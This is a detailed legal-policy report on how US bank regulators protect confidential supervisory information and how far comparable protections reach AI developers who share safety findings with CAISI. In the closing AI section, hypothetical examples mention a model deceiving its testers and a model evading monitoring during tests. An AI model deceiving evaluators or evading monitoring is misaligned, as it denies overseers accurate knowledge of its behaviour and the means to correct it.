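# Bank confidential supervisory information rules as a model for what AI developers tell regulators

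## What confidential supervisory information is, and who may disclose it

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) is nonpublic information that a US bank regulator creates or obtains through supervision, such as an examination report or a supervisory letter. Federal rules restrict disclosure by both the regulator and the bank. The rules address a problem that also exists outside banking. A firm that tells a regulator about its weaknesses risks having that information reach the press, its rivals or people who want to sue it. If the firm expects this, it has reason to say less and put less in writing.

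Developers of the most capable AI models face the same choice when they share safety information with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for the British government. Bank regulators have dealt with the problem for far longer and have detailed rules for it.

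### Bank supervision and the case for secrecy

Three federal agencies do most of the supervision of US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises banks' parent companies, called bank holding companies, and state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, handles failed banks and supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. A bank and its parent company may well have different supervisors.

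Supervision centers on the examination, in which agency examiners inspect the bank's records and question its staff. They then write a report of examination for the bank's management on what they found and what they want corrected. Much of the report is judgement about risks that have not yet caused harm, such as excessive lending to one industry or controls that would miss a fraud. The public sees almost nothing from supervision except final orders and a few other documents that the law requires the agencies to publish.

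Regulators give two reasons for this secrecy, both of which the OCC (2026) sets out in a proposal to loosen its own rules. The first is that supervision depends on a frank exchange between bank and examiner, and neither will be frank unless they are confident that the exchange will stay private. The second is that disclosure could cause a bank run. A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so it cannot repay everyone at once. News that examiners have found a weakness could drive away depositors, investors and business partners, and so bring down a bank that would otherwise have had time to fix the weakness. The OCC links the two reasons by arguing that fear of a public reaction would lead examiners to soften their criticism and bankers to hold back facts. The agency bases this argument on its experience as a supervisor and does not measure how much secrecy increases candour, which is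 one of the critics' objections.

### What counts as CSI

The Federal Reserve defines confidential supervisory information (CSI) in its *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*, at title 12, part 261 of the Code of Federal Regulations (12 CFR 261). CSI is nonpublic information that falls under Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request federal records. Exemption 8 covers bank examination records. CSI includes whatever the Federal Reserve creates or obtains to further its supervisory, investigatory or enforcement work on an institution, and "any information derived from or related to such information". Examples include examination reports, supervisory assessments, investigators' requests for documents and ordinary supervisory correspondence.

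The definition also covers information in documents that the regulator neither wrote nor holds. If a bank's board minutes record what an examiner said about the bank's cash reserves, that passage of the minutes is CSI.

Some banks and their lawyers wanted narrower wording. One commenter found "related to" vague and possibly too broad. The Federal Reserve Board kept the phrase, explaining in the notice for its last revision, *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), that the definition had always contained it and that the Board knew of no trouble in practice. Another commenter suggested limiting CSI to information that the public would misjudge and that the Board had clearly marked as confidential. The Board refused, arguing that nobody could say objectively what the public would misjudge and that the suggestion did not fit the purpose of the protection, which is to preserve candour.

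The other two agencies start from broader categories. The OCC's rule, in 12 CFR 4, covers "non-public OCC information", meaning information that the agency creates or obtains in performing its duties and may withhold under FOIA. This can include material about the OCC itself as well as about banks. People in the field commonly call the supervisory part CSI, although the current rule does not define that term. The FDIC's rule, in 12 CFR 309, likewise applies to records exempt from release under FOIA.

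### Whose information it is

The Federal Reserve treats CSI as its own property, whoever holds it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody who holds CSI may use it for an unauthorised purpose, or disclose it outside the listed exceptions, without prior written permission from the Board's General Counsel. This applies even to the bank that the information is about, so a bank may not advertise an excellent examination report or publish one it considers unfair.

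The regulator has more freedom to disclose CSI than the bank does. A federal statute allows the Federal Reserve Board to disclose it to any person the Board "determines to be proper". When the Board proposed revising its rules in 2019, one commenter asked it to promise to release CSI only where withholding it would be manifestly contrary to the public interest. The Board declined in its final notice the following year. The rules forbid its individual employees, however, to disclose nonpublic information except to colleagues who need it for official duties. The OCC's ban also covers former employees. The regulator as an institution therefore decides on disclosure, and a bank cannot waive secrecy on its own, even when secrecy no longer benefits the bank.

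The ban on disclosure applies even when a banker is subpoenaed. A banker who receives a subpoena for the Federal Reserve's CSI must tell the Board's General Counsel, appear at the appointed time and "respectfully decline" to hand the information over. If the court orders disclosure, the banker must continue to decline and report back to the Board. The banker may disclose the information only if the Board gives permission, or if a federal court orders disclosure after the Board has had a chance to object. A litigant who wants CSI is supposed to apply to the Board, describing the documents narrowly, explaining why no other source will do, and committing to obtain a protective order. The General Counsel may approve the request only if the litigant shows a substantial need that outweighs confidentiality. How far judges accept these rules depends on the bank examination privilege, a separate doctrine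 that the courts developed.

The OCC's current rule also refers to 18 U.S.C. 641, which makes it a crime to steal government property or knowingly convert it to one's own use, punishable by a fine or prison. The statute is relevant because the government claims to own examination reports, so a banker who passes one on without authority has arguably disposed of government property. The Federal Reserve Board defended the same reading in 2020, but said that a person who discloses CSI inadvertently lacks criminal intent and would not be prosecuted under the statute.

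The Federal Reserve's rule makes exceptions to these prohibitions. A bank may share CSI with its own directors, officers and employees, and with those of its affiliates (companies under common control with it), "when necessary or appropriate for business purposes". It may show CSI to outside lawyers and auditors when their work calls for it. It may also give consultants, contractors and technology suppliers the CSI they need to provide their services, once they have agreed in writing to keep it confidential and use it only for that purpose. The bank must keep a written record of what it discloses to them and produce it on request.

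A bank may share CSI with another bank regulator if its contact at the regional Reserve Bank consents, but only in documents that the bank prepared for its own business. The Federal Reserve itself gives its examination reports to other regulators. The bank must ask permission to share CSI with anyone else, such as a prospective buyer of the bank.

### One report, two copies

Suppose a bank's risk department writes a report for the bank's managers on its exposure to commercial property, and the bank later gives a copy to an examiner. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, the copy in the agency's files is confidential supervisory information (CSI), but the bank's own copy is not, so long as the bank prepared it for its own business purposes and it contains no CSI from elsewhere. These rules therefore allow the bank to publish its copy, while a member of the public who asks the Federal Reserve for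 the agency's copy can expect a refusal.

Banks read the Federal Reserve Board's draft definition of confidential supervisory information (CSI) to mean that any internal document with some connection to supervision would become CSI, whatever its contents. The Board agreed that the draft was unclear and reworded it in 2020.

Small changes in the facts can still change what counts as CSI. If the risk department adds a page about what examiners told the bank last spring, that page is CSI in both copies. A report is harder to classify if the department wrote it because examiners had criticised the bank's controls, but it never mentions the criticism. A commenter asked the Board to clarify that "business as usual" documents like this are not CSI. The Board declined and left each bank to settle such questions with its supervisors case by case.

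The OCC has proposed a firmer test. The restrictions would not apply to a document that the bank created or collected for its own business purposes if the document is in the bank's possession, was not prepared for a bank regulator in response to supervisory or enforcement activity, and does not contain or summarise supervisory feedback. The OCC gives the example of a business plan, where the agency's copy would be CSI but the bank's copy would be an ordinary company document.

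Under either version, the restrictions cover the examiner's opinions and the agency's files, but the bank may still disclose the underlying facts. A bank cannot make an embarrassing internal finding secret by giving it to a regulator, and it keeps control of any work of its own that it shares. That control would matter just as much to an AI developer sharing internal test results.

### How the three agencies came apart

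The Federal Reserve's current exceptions took effect on October 15, 2020. The Federal Reserve Board's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2019), which proposed the change, explains that a bank could previously share CSI with its parent holding company but not with its other affiliates. The proposal would have limited sharing to people with a "need for the information in the performance of official duties". Commenters feared that examiners would second-guess every internal email under this test, and the Board adopted the OCC's looser "business purposes" wording. It also dropped the prior-approval requirement for consultants and contractors.

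The Federal Reserve Board turned down several larger requests. Some commenters wanted banks to be free to compare their results from the same horizontal review, in which examiners look at one line of business across several firms. The Board answered that competitors might misuse market-sensitive information, and that advice fitted to one firm's risks could mislead another. It also declined to add exceptions for merger negotiations or for securities law, which may require a listed bank to tell investors about matters that the rules on confidential supervisory information forbid it to reveal. It said those questions needed a consistent answer from all the agencies.

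The OCC's current rule is roughly comparable. Where business requires it, a national bank may share non-public OCC information with its officers, directors, employees, lawyers and auditors, and in some cases with consultants. The FDIC is much stricter. According to its *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a bank currently needs prior approval for almost any disclosure outside the bank, with a limited exception for giving certain examination materials to its parent holding company.

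That requirement applies even to the bank's own outside lawyers. Banking lawyers Dustin Nofziger and Pinchus Raice point out in Mondaq's *Nofziger and Raice Recommend FDIC Modernize Rules Governing Confidential Supervisory Information* that, unlike the FDIC, the other federal banking agencies and New York's financial regulator all let a bank show CSI to outside regulatory counsel without asking permission. The FDIC concedes that it routinely approves many of the requests it receives, and that requiring approval in those cases appears to serve no significant policy objective.

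### The 2026 proposals

The FDIC published a proposal to relax its rule on June 30, 2026, its first major revision in about 30 years. The OCC followed with its own proposal on August 5. The OCC argues its current rule gives confidentiality too much weight. It says the rule keeps banks from talking to people who could help fix the problems examiners have found, discourages banks from even asking for permission, and leaves the public with too little information to judge the agency's work.

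Both proposals would replace much of the case-by-case approval with a list of people a bank may tell without asking first. The table compares them with the Federal Reserve's rule.

| Recipient | Federal Reserve (in force) | FDIC (proposed) | OCC (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | Yes | Yes, with an enforceable confidentiality agreement | Yes, on the same terms as other service providers |
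| Other service providers | Yes, with written confidentiality terms and a record of disclosures | Yes, with an agreement; includes financial-technology partners | Yes, if US-incorporated, with an agreement and a log |
| Candidate for a senior executive post | No | After a job offer, with an agreement | Once interviews have begun, one candidate at a time, with board approval and an agreement |
| Potential merger partner | No | Up to three other insured banks in five years, with an agreement | Up to three, during good-faith negotiations, with an agreement |
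| Majority shareholder | No separate exception | Yes, with an agreement | Under consideration |
| Non-profit researchers and trade associations | No | Under consideration | Yes, for anonymised, aggregated work, with an agreement |

This design relies mainly on the confidentiality agreements. An ordinary agreement between a bank and its consultant would give the regulator no contractual rights. Both agencies would therefore require a clause that makes the regulator a third-party beneficiary, an outsider who may enforce the contract, and lets it sue in federal court in Washington. The recipient could use the information only for the stated purpose and could not pass it on.

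The OCC would go further by requiring recipients to return or destroy the material when the purpose of the disclosure ended, and requiring the parties to report any breach to the agency. A service provider would have to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank were performing the service itself. The FDIC has asked for comment on whether to require something similar. Both agencies would move from requiring permission beforehand to enforcing the rules afterwards, which would protect CSI only as well as they can detect breaches.

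The FDIC would let a holding company share its subsidiary bank's CSI on the same terms as the bank. The OCC left this out of its proposed rule because it does not supervise holding companies and would find it hard to tell whether they were following the agreements and keeping the logs. It is still considering the idea.

The existing ban causes the most difficulty in mergers. A buyer who cannot see the examiners' criticisms cannot know whether it is able to fix the problems, and the OCC acknowledges that the need for this information tempts the parties to get around the rules. Under the new exception, the OCC would require the prospective partner to do its own investigation, waive any claim against the OCC over errors in the CSI, and promise in writing not to refer to the CSI in any agreement with the bank. The written promise protects examiners, because if a merger contract made completion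 depend on a particular supervisory rating, people with money at stake would have a reason to press examiners to give it.

Each proposal would also relax secrecy for information that is at least 25 years old. The FDIC would let the bank itself disclose such information, subject to privacy and trade-secret law, unless the agency told it otherwise. The OCC, when answering a FOIA request for a record of that age, would withhold it as non-public OCC information only if an exemption applied and the agency also had good cause. The OCC reasons that after so long, most of the people involved have left and the criticisms no longer describe the bank. It also thinks bankers are unlikely to be less candid with examiners today because someone might read the record in 25 years.

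The law firm Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) compares the two texts and notes that only the OCC would remove the reference to criminal prosecution. The OCC says that the reference discourages lawful disclosure, that the Justice Department, not the OCC, decides on prosecutions, and that recent case law casts doubt on when section 641 applies to this kind of information. The OCC could still refer a case to prosecutors but would not expect to do so "absent extraordinary circumstances". The proposal accordingly narrows the OCC's claim of ownership to information in its own possession, and to information held elsewhere only to the extent that its restrictions on disclosure still apply.

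While they proposed to let banks share more, the agencies tightened their own handling of the most sensitive material, which a legal ban on disclosure does not protect from intruders in the agencies' systems. In July 2026 all three said they would limit how they send and store this material, partly by reviewing documents on the bank's premises (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). In a joint announcement distributed by the FDIC, they also promised to tell affected banks of any material data breach involving CSI within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevented them.

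Comments on both proposals closed on October 5, 2026, after the FDIC extended its deadline from August 31. As of early October, neither agency had issued a final rule, and the Federal Reserve had not proposed similar changes. Morrison Foerster expects material differences among the three agencies' rules to remain even if both proposals are finalized unchanged, so a bank would still have to check which agency's information it held before deciding whom it could tell.

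## Three separate protections: public-records exemption, examination privilege and non-waiver statute

The rules on confidential supervisory information (CSI) restrict what banks and regulators may disclose, but outsiders can still demand documents, and the law that applies depends on who is asking. If a journalist files a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the regulator can refuse it under Exemption 8. A shareholder who sues the bank can demand documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The regulator can then assert the bank examination privilege, which judges created. A narrower protection, the federal statute 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), lets a bank show its lawyer's advice to an examiner without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else.

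### Exemption 8

Exemption 8, one of nine exemptions in FOIA, covers matters "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" prepared by or for an agency responsible for financial institutions. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, noted in *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* (1995) that a FOIA exemption allows the agency holding a record to withhold it but does not require the agency to do so. The duty of secrecy comes from the CSI rules. Exemption 8 has no exception for good cause, so showing an urgent need for the record does not help a requester.

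Courts have read the exemption very broadly. According to the Department of Justice's FOIA guide, courts attribute it to regulators' two usual reasons for secrecy, the risk of bank runs and the need for candour. Judges have allowed agencies to withhold entire examination reports, documents collected during examinations, state regulators' reports, and records about banks that closed years earlier. They have also stretched "financial institutions" to include investment advisers, securities brokers and debt collectors.

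Courts disagree about whether Exemption 8 covers purely factual material. The federal trial court in Washington, D.C., has let agencies withhold facts along with opinions, while a few trial courts elsewhere have refused to extend the exemption to purely factual material. One court in Virginia agreed that such material falls outside the exemption but upheld the withholding because release would have damaged cooperation between banks and regulators.

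Congress made an exception for expensive bank failures. When a bank causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, the inspector general of its regulator must review what happened and write a report. The agency must release that report on request and may not use Exemption 8 to withhold information about the bank, although it must protect the identity of customers.

Exemption 8 no longer gives the "absolute protection" that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described in 1980, though lawyers still quote the phrase. Since 2016, an agency relying on the exemption must also show that it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits disclosure. It must also release any part of the record that it can separate out and disclose without that harm.

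The D.C. Circuit's *Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, Inc. v. United States Department of Justice* (2024) applied the new test to a report on the bank HSBC. In 2012 prosecutors agreed to defer money-laundering charges against HSBC if it accepted an independent monitor, who reported on its controls in 2015. Leopold, a BuzzFeed journalist, requested the report in 2019. The Justice Department withheld all of it, even though a judge in an earlier case had concluded that the risks of release could be managed by redacting employees' identities, weaknesses that criminals could exploit, and material from foreign regulators.

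A trial judge accepted the Department's position, but the appeals court sent the case back. It held that an agency must show that the exemption covers a record and then separately show what harm disclosure would cause. The Department had argued that releasing any part would discourage banks and foreign regulators from cooperating, but had not explained how each part would do so. The court did not order release, and said the trial judge could still reach the same result on better evidence.

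The trial judge refused to rule for either side in March 2025 but later ruled for the Department in *Leopold v. DOJ* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). Leopold and BuzzFeed appealed again. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ*, which the Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed before the court had scheduled argument, supported the Department. An agency may therefore still be able to withhold a whole report, but it can no longer justify doing so with only a general appeal to candour.

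### The bank examination privilege

FOIA exemptions do not determine what a litigant can obtain in discovery. The leading decision on that question is the D.C. Circuit's *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992). Shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, a bank holding company with loans in New England, claimed that its officers had inflated the share price by making falsely optimistic statements about bad loans. They wanted the examination reports to show what the officers knew at the time. Fleet refused to produce them, citing the regulators' confidentiality rules, so the shareholders subpoenaed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve Board.

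The trial judge ordered the agencies to produce the reports, mainly because Fleet already had copies. The judge advised regulators who wanted secrecy, "Don't send these documents to the bank." The appeals court held that this was a legal error. Regulators send a report to a bank so that the bank can respond to the criticisms and correct the problems, and a privilege that ended at that point would be useless.

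The court justified the privilege by describing how supervision works. Examiners comment, the bank responds, and the two sides settle most disagreements without formal action. In 1991 the OCC supervised about 3,800 national banks but issued 83 cease-and-desist orders. The court accepted that this informal process depends on candour, citing earlier rulings but no evidence of how bankers behave when they expect disclosure.

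The examination privilege covers only the agency's opinions and recommendations. Suppose an examiner writes that a bank has lent $400 million to local property developers and that its managers are underestimating the likely losses. The privilege protects the criticism of the managers, which is an opinion, but not the amount of lending, which is a fact. In the Fleet case, the appeals court upheld the order to produce the factual parts of examiners' interview notes. It also noted that some trial judges, after reading examination reports in private, had found parts of them mainly factual.

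Even an opinion loses its protection if the litigant shows good cause. The judge must weigh at least five factors:

- how relevant the evidence is
- whether the litigant can get other evidence
- how serious the lawsuit and its issues are
- what role the government plays in the lawsuit
- whether disclosure would make government employees more timid in future

The judge will often need to read the documents privately before deciding. If the litigant wins, the judge can still order redactions or restrict who may see the documents. The appeals court left it to the trial judge to apply the factors to Fleet's reports.

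A year later, in *John W. Pyron v. Svenska Handelsbanken* (1993), the D.C. Circuit made clear that a document can be CSI without being privileged. It told a trial judge not to rely exclusively on the Federal Reserve's CSI regulations when deciding whether documents were privileged. It added that a litigant may have "no satisfactory substitute" for an examination report, because the report records events as they happened. The availability of other evidence is therefore a factor that can favor the party seeking the report.

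The examination privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank that wants to keep an examiner's criticism out of court needs its regulator to claim the privilege. When one bank faced a deadline to produce 12 years of examination reports for private inspection, the OCC told the bank's lawyers not to comply, explaining in a 1997 letter that "The privilege belongs to the OCC". The lawyer Epstein finds in *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* that courts in every federal circuit recognise the privilege, but that banks cannot defend it without the regulator's support.

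### Selective waiver and the non-waiver statute

A bank also has its own privileges. The most important is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A client who voluntarily shows such a communication to an outsider generally waives the privilege, and an opponent in a lawsuit can then demand the document.

Some companies have argued that they should be able to disclose a privileged document to the government alone and keep the privilege against everyone else, which lawyers call selective waiver. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit accepted the idea in 1978, fearing that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate misconduct. Most of the other circuits have since rejected it. *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate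 Governance, 2012) counts nine that had rejected it before the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, did the same.

The Ninth Circuit's *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012) arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and film producer, worked with the heirs of Superman's creators against the publisher D.C. Comics. A lawyer who had worked for one of Toberoff's companies allegedly took copies of documents and sent them to D.C. Comics. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate. At his request, they issued a subpoena for the documents, and they promised in a letter not to give them to private parties except as the law or a court order might require. Toberoff handed over everything without redactions. The court agreed with D.C. Comics that this disclosure had waived the privilege.

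The Ninth Circuit reasoned that attorney-client privilege exists to make clients frank with their lawyers, whereas selective waiver encourages cooperation with the government. A judge on another appeals court had argued in dissent that cooperation serves the same ultimate goal, getting people to obey the law. The Ninth Circuit conceded that he might be right, but thought that protecting cooperation would create a new privilege, which Congress was better placed to do. Congress had considered several proposals for selective waiver and rejected most of them. The court also doubted that the protection was necessary, since companies had kept cooperating with the government without it.

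The prosecutors' promise of confidentiality did not help Toberoff, because a promise made after a client has received legal advice cannot have encouraged the client to be frank when seeking it. The Ninth Circuit rejected the possibility, left open by some other circuits, that a confidentiality agreement might preserve the privilege. The subpoena did not help either, because Toberoff had asked for it and had not tried to assert the privilege. The decision binds federal courts in California when they apply federal privilege law. State privilege law would normally apply to state-law claims like those in the Superman case, but nobody had objected to using federal law there.

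For banks, Congress had already changed the result in 2006 by adding section 1828(x) to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. The text, published on GovInfo, covers "any person" who submits information to a listed authority "for any purpose in the course of any supervisory or regulatory process". The listed authorities are the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), federal banking agencies, state bank supervisors and foreign banking authorities. A person who submits a privileged document keeps the privilege, under federal or state law, against everyone except the authority that received it. The privilege holder can invoke the statute directly, so a bank does not need its regulator's help to keep a lawyer's memo out of a lawsuit.

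Section 1828(x) creates no privilege, so a bank cannot use it to withhold a document that was not privileged before the bank submitted it. The statute also does not protect disclosures to agencies outside its list or disclosures made outside the supervisory or regulatory process. Congress specified that the statute does not imply that such disclosures waive privilege. Courts must decide that question under the ordinary law, which in most federal circuits means the rule against selective waiver.

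Congress created the CFPB in 2010 without adding it to the list. The bureau tried to reassure banks with a rule, *Confidential Treatment of Privileged Information* (2012), which provided that submitting information to the bureau would not waive any privilege, but calls for Congress to act continued. The law firm Orrick's *Special Alert* (2012) describes the eventual bill as a "legislative fix" that many observers had wanted. *Public Law 112–215* (2012) added the bureau to the list on December 20, 2012. It also amended a companion provision that lets federal agencies share privileged information with one another without waiving the privilege, as the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains.

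Whether a bank may refuse to submit privileged documents remains disputed. The law firm Farella Braun reports that the federal bank regulators claim access to such material, and quotes the CFPB's position that it "can compel privileged information pursuant to its supervisory authority". The firm warns that examiners may question a bank's in-house lawyers about advice that prosecutors and securities regulators usually cannot obtain. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues the opposite position. Section 1828(x) covers what happens after a bank submits a document, but does not require banks to submit any.

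### Why a court-made privilege is weaker

Section 1828(x) expressly preserves privileges under both federal and state law. The bank examination privilege is not statutory, so its reach depends on Federal Rule of Evidence 501. Under that rule, federal courts apply judge-made federal privileges when federal law governs the case, and state privilege law when state law supplies the claim or defence. The latter usually happens in diversity cases, which reach federal court because the parties come from different states.

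Epstein uses two cases from 2015 to show that whether federal or state law protects examination records depends on the type of lawsuit, not on whether a federal or state regulator conducted the examination. In one, *SBAV v. Porter Bancorp*, a diversity case in Kentucky, the plaintiff wanted records of examinations by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve. The judge held that Kentucky law applied and that Kentucky did not treat examination records as privileged, so the two federal regulators could not use the federal privilege to protect their own records.

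In *Fisher v. Ocwen Loan Servicing*, the plaintiff sued in Texas under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, and sought examination records from West Virginia's bank regulator. West Virginia law would have kept the records out of the lawsuit. The judge applied the weaker federal privilege because the claim was federal, then found good cause to order disclosure.

Both are trial-court decisions, so they do not bind other courts. The parties in *SBAV* settled while the regulators were asking the judge to reconsider, and the judge later vacated the ruling as moot. The reasoning still follows from Rule 501, and a bankruptcy court in Vermont took the same approach to FDIC records in 1998. Epstein argues that courts could avoid the result by treating bank supervision as a uniquely federal interest that displaces state law, as they sometimes do with foreign relations.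 Until courts or Congress act, a bank has to consider the law of every state where someone might sue it. Delaware strictly protects examination records, while Washington allows disclosure of relevant parts that a litigant cannot get elsewhere. Michigan's highest court held in 1934 that the state's secrecy law did not stop officials from testifying.

Suspicious activity reports show what a statute would change. Banks file these reports to alert the government to possible crimes, and the Bank Secrecy Act forbids them to tell anyone involved in the transaction that they have filed one. Federal regulations extend the ban to any information that would reveal a report's existence. Because a statute requires this secrecy, Rule 501 does not confine it to cases under federal law. Federal courts also apply it in diversity cases, state courts respect it, and a litigant cannot overcome it by showing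 good cause.

Regulators cannot give examination reports the same protection by rule. The law firm Dorsey's *The Bank Examination Privilege* (2017) quotes the OCC's regulation, which declares the agency's non-public information "confidential and privileged". Epstein points out that no statute authorises the agencies to create a privilege that binds federal courts, so the regulation expresses the OCC's policy and Rule 501 still governs.

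Congress has twice passed up a chance to enact the missing statute. In 1972 the Supreme Court sent it draft rules of evidence that included a privilege for official information, covering anything exempt from release under FOIA. The privilege would have extended Exemption 8 to private lawsuits, protected facts, and allowed no good-cause exception. Congress left specific privileges out of the rules so that judges could develop them over time.

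The Bank Examination Report Protection Act, a bill from the late 1990s, would have made all CSI privileged and required litigants to request it from the regulator instead of the bank. If the regulator refused, a judge could usually have done little more than check that the documents were CSI. Federal and state regulators supported the bill, but it stalled, and Epstein found no clear explanation for this in the legislative record.

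### Three documents in three disputes

Suppose a bank gives a Federal Reserve examiner two documents: a memo in which its lawyer assesses whether some of its loans broke the law, and a report by its risk department on losses in the same loans. The risk department wrote its report for the bank's managers, not to obtain legal advice. The examiner later sends the bank a letter criticising its lending. A journalist requests all three documents from the Federal Reserve, and investors demand them in two federal lawsuits against the bank.

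| Document | FOIA request | Suit under federal law | Suit under state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's memo | The Federal Reserve may withhold it under Exemption 8 if it can show foreseeable harm | The bank may withhold it; section 1828(x) preserves attorney-client privilege | The bank may withhold it if state law makes it privileged; section 1828(x) prevents waiver |
| Internal risk report | The Federal Reserve may withhold its copy on the same terms | The bank must normally produce its own copy | The bank must normally produce its own copy, unless state law protects it |
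| Examiner's letter | The Federal Reserve may withhold it on the same terms | The Federal Reserve may claim the examination privilege for opinions, but not facts; good cause overrides the claim | State privilege law decides; in Kentucky, on the reasoning in *SBAV*, the letter has no protection |

The risk report has the least protection in court because it contains neither legal advice nor an examiner's opinion. The examiner's letter is more awkward for the bank because, even if state law gives the letter no privilege, it is still CSI, and the bank may not produce it without the Federal Reserve Board's consent or a federal court order.

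## What has been proposed for AI developers, and what protects their disclosures today

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cannot compel AI developers to disclose anything to it, and developers give it models and safety information under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. The government's announcement set out no confidentiality terms. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

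Telling CAISI about a problem such as a dangerous capability can still hurt a lab, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and the rest of the department might act on the information. Mark Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the department recently imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations.

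None of the three banking protections covers CAISI. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and the non-waiver statute, section 1828(x), cover only financial regulators, and no court has extended the bank examination privilege to CAISI. An AI developer therefore has to rely on laws that apply to companies in general.

### Exemption 4

The most useful of these laws is Exemption 4 of FOIA. It covers trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and comes from outside the government.

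The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a newspaper had asked for data on food stamp spending at individual stores. Lower courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A lab's unpublished test results would probably meet this test if CAISI had promised to keep them private.

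The information must also be commercial, which is less certain for safety findings. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), the government had withheld details that could identify companies supplying a drug for executions. The D.C. Circuit held that information does not become commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. A description of a lab's training methods has an obvious commercial use, but it would be harder to show that a log of a model deceiving its testers is commercial, because the lab could not rely only on the argument that publication would drive away customers.

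Even if Exemption 4 applies, the agency must normally show foreseeable harm before withholding information, as with Exemption 8. The lab also gets some protection from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies must usually warn a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, so the company has time to object.

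### Three documents from a lab

Suppose a lab gives CAISI its lawyer's memo on whether the lab broke a state AI law, and its safety team's report on tests in which a new model evaded monitoring. CAISI runs its own tests and sends the lab a letter criticising its safeguards. A journalist requests all three documents from CAISI, and investors suing the lab in federal court demand them in discovery.

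| Document | FOIA request to CAISI | Investors' lawsuit | Position of a bank with a similar document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's memo | CAISI may withhold it under Exemption 4 if it counts as commercial | In most federal circuits, the lab has waived attorney-client privilege by sharing it | Section 1828(x) preserves the privilege |
| Safety team's report | CAISI may withhold commercial information that the lab keeps private | The lab must normally produce its own copy | The bank must also produce its own copy, but Exemption 8 gives the regulator's copy broader protection |
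| CAISI's letter | CAISI may withhold passages that would reveal the lab's confidential business information | The lab must normally produce it | Exemption 8 can cover the whole letter, and the regulator may claim the examination privilege for its opinions |

CAISI's letter is the document most like a bank examination report, but it has the weakest protection from a FOIA request. Exemption 4 covers only information that comes from outside the government, so CAISI's own conclusions do not qualify. Exemption 5, which protects the government's internal deliberations, generally does not cover a letter an agency has sent to a company.

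The agreement between CAISI and the lab could partly fill this gap if it were a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that federal laboratories often use to work with companies. Federal law would then let the agency protect results of the joint research from FOIA for up to five years if they would count as trade secrets or confidential business information had the company supplied them.

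The lab can protect its lawyer's memo by not sending it, since CAISI can't require the lab to hand it over. CAISI would then learn what happened but not how serious the lab's lawyers thought it was. If the lab waives privilege by sharing the memo, Federal Rule of Evidence 502 extends the waiver to other privileged documents on the same subject only if the waiver was intentional and fairness requires a court to consider those documents together with the memo.

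A lab's incident investigation may have a separate protection, known as work product, if the lab prepared it because it expected a lawsuit. A company usually loses this protection only by disclosing the document to an opponent or making an opponent much more likely to obtain it. After the export controls on Fable 5, a court might reasonably ask whether the Commerce Department was a potential opponent.

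AI developers also face no equivalent of the ban on disclosing confidential supervisory information (CSI). Unlike a bank, a developer may publish its examiner's favourable findings and withhold the unfavourable ones, unless its agreement with CAISI forbids this.

### California, the European Union and the United Kingdom

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some reports more clearly than federal law does. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law exempts both kinds of report from California's public-records act. It lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but they must first strongly consider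 trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. SB 53 contains no non-waiver clause, and FOIA would apply to a copy that reached a federal agency.

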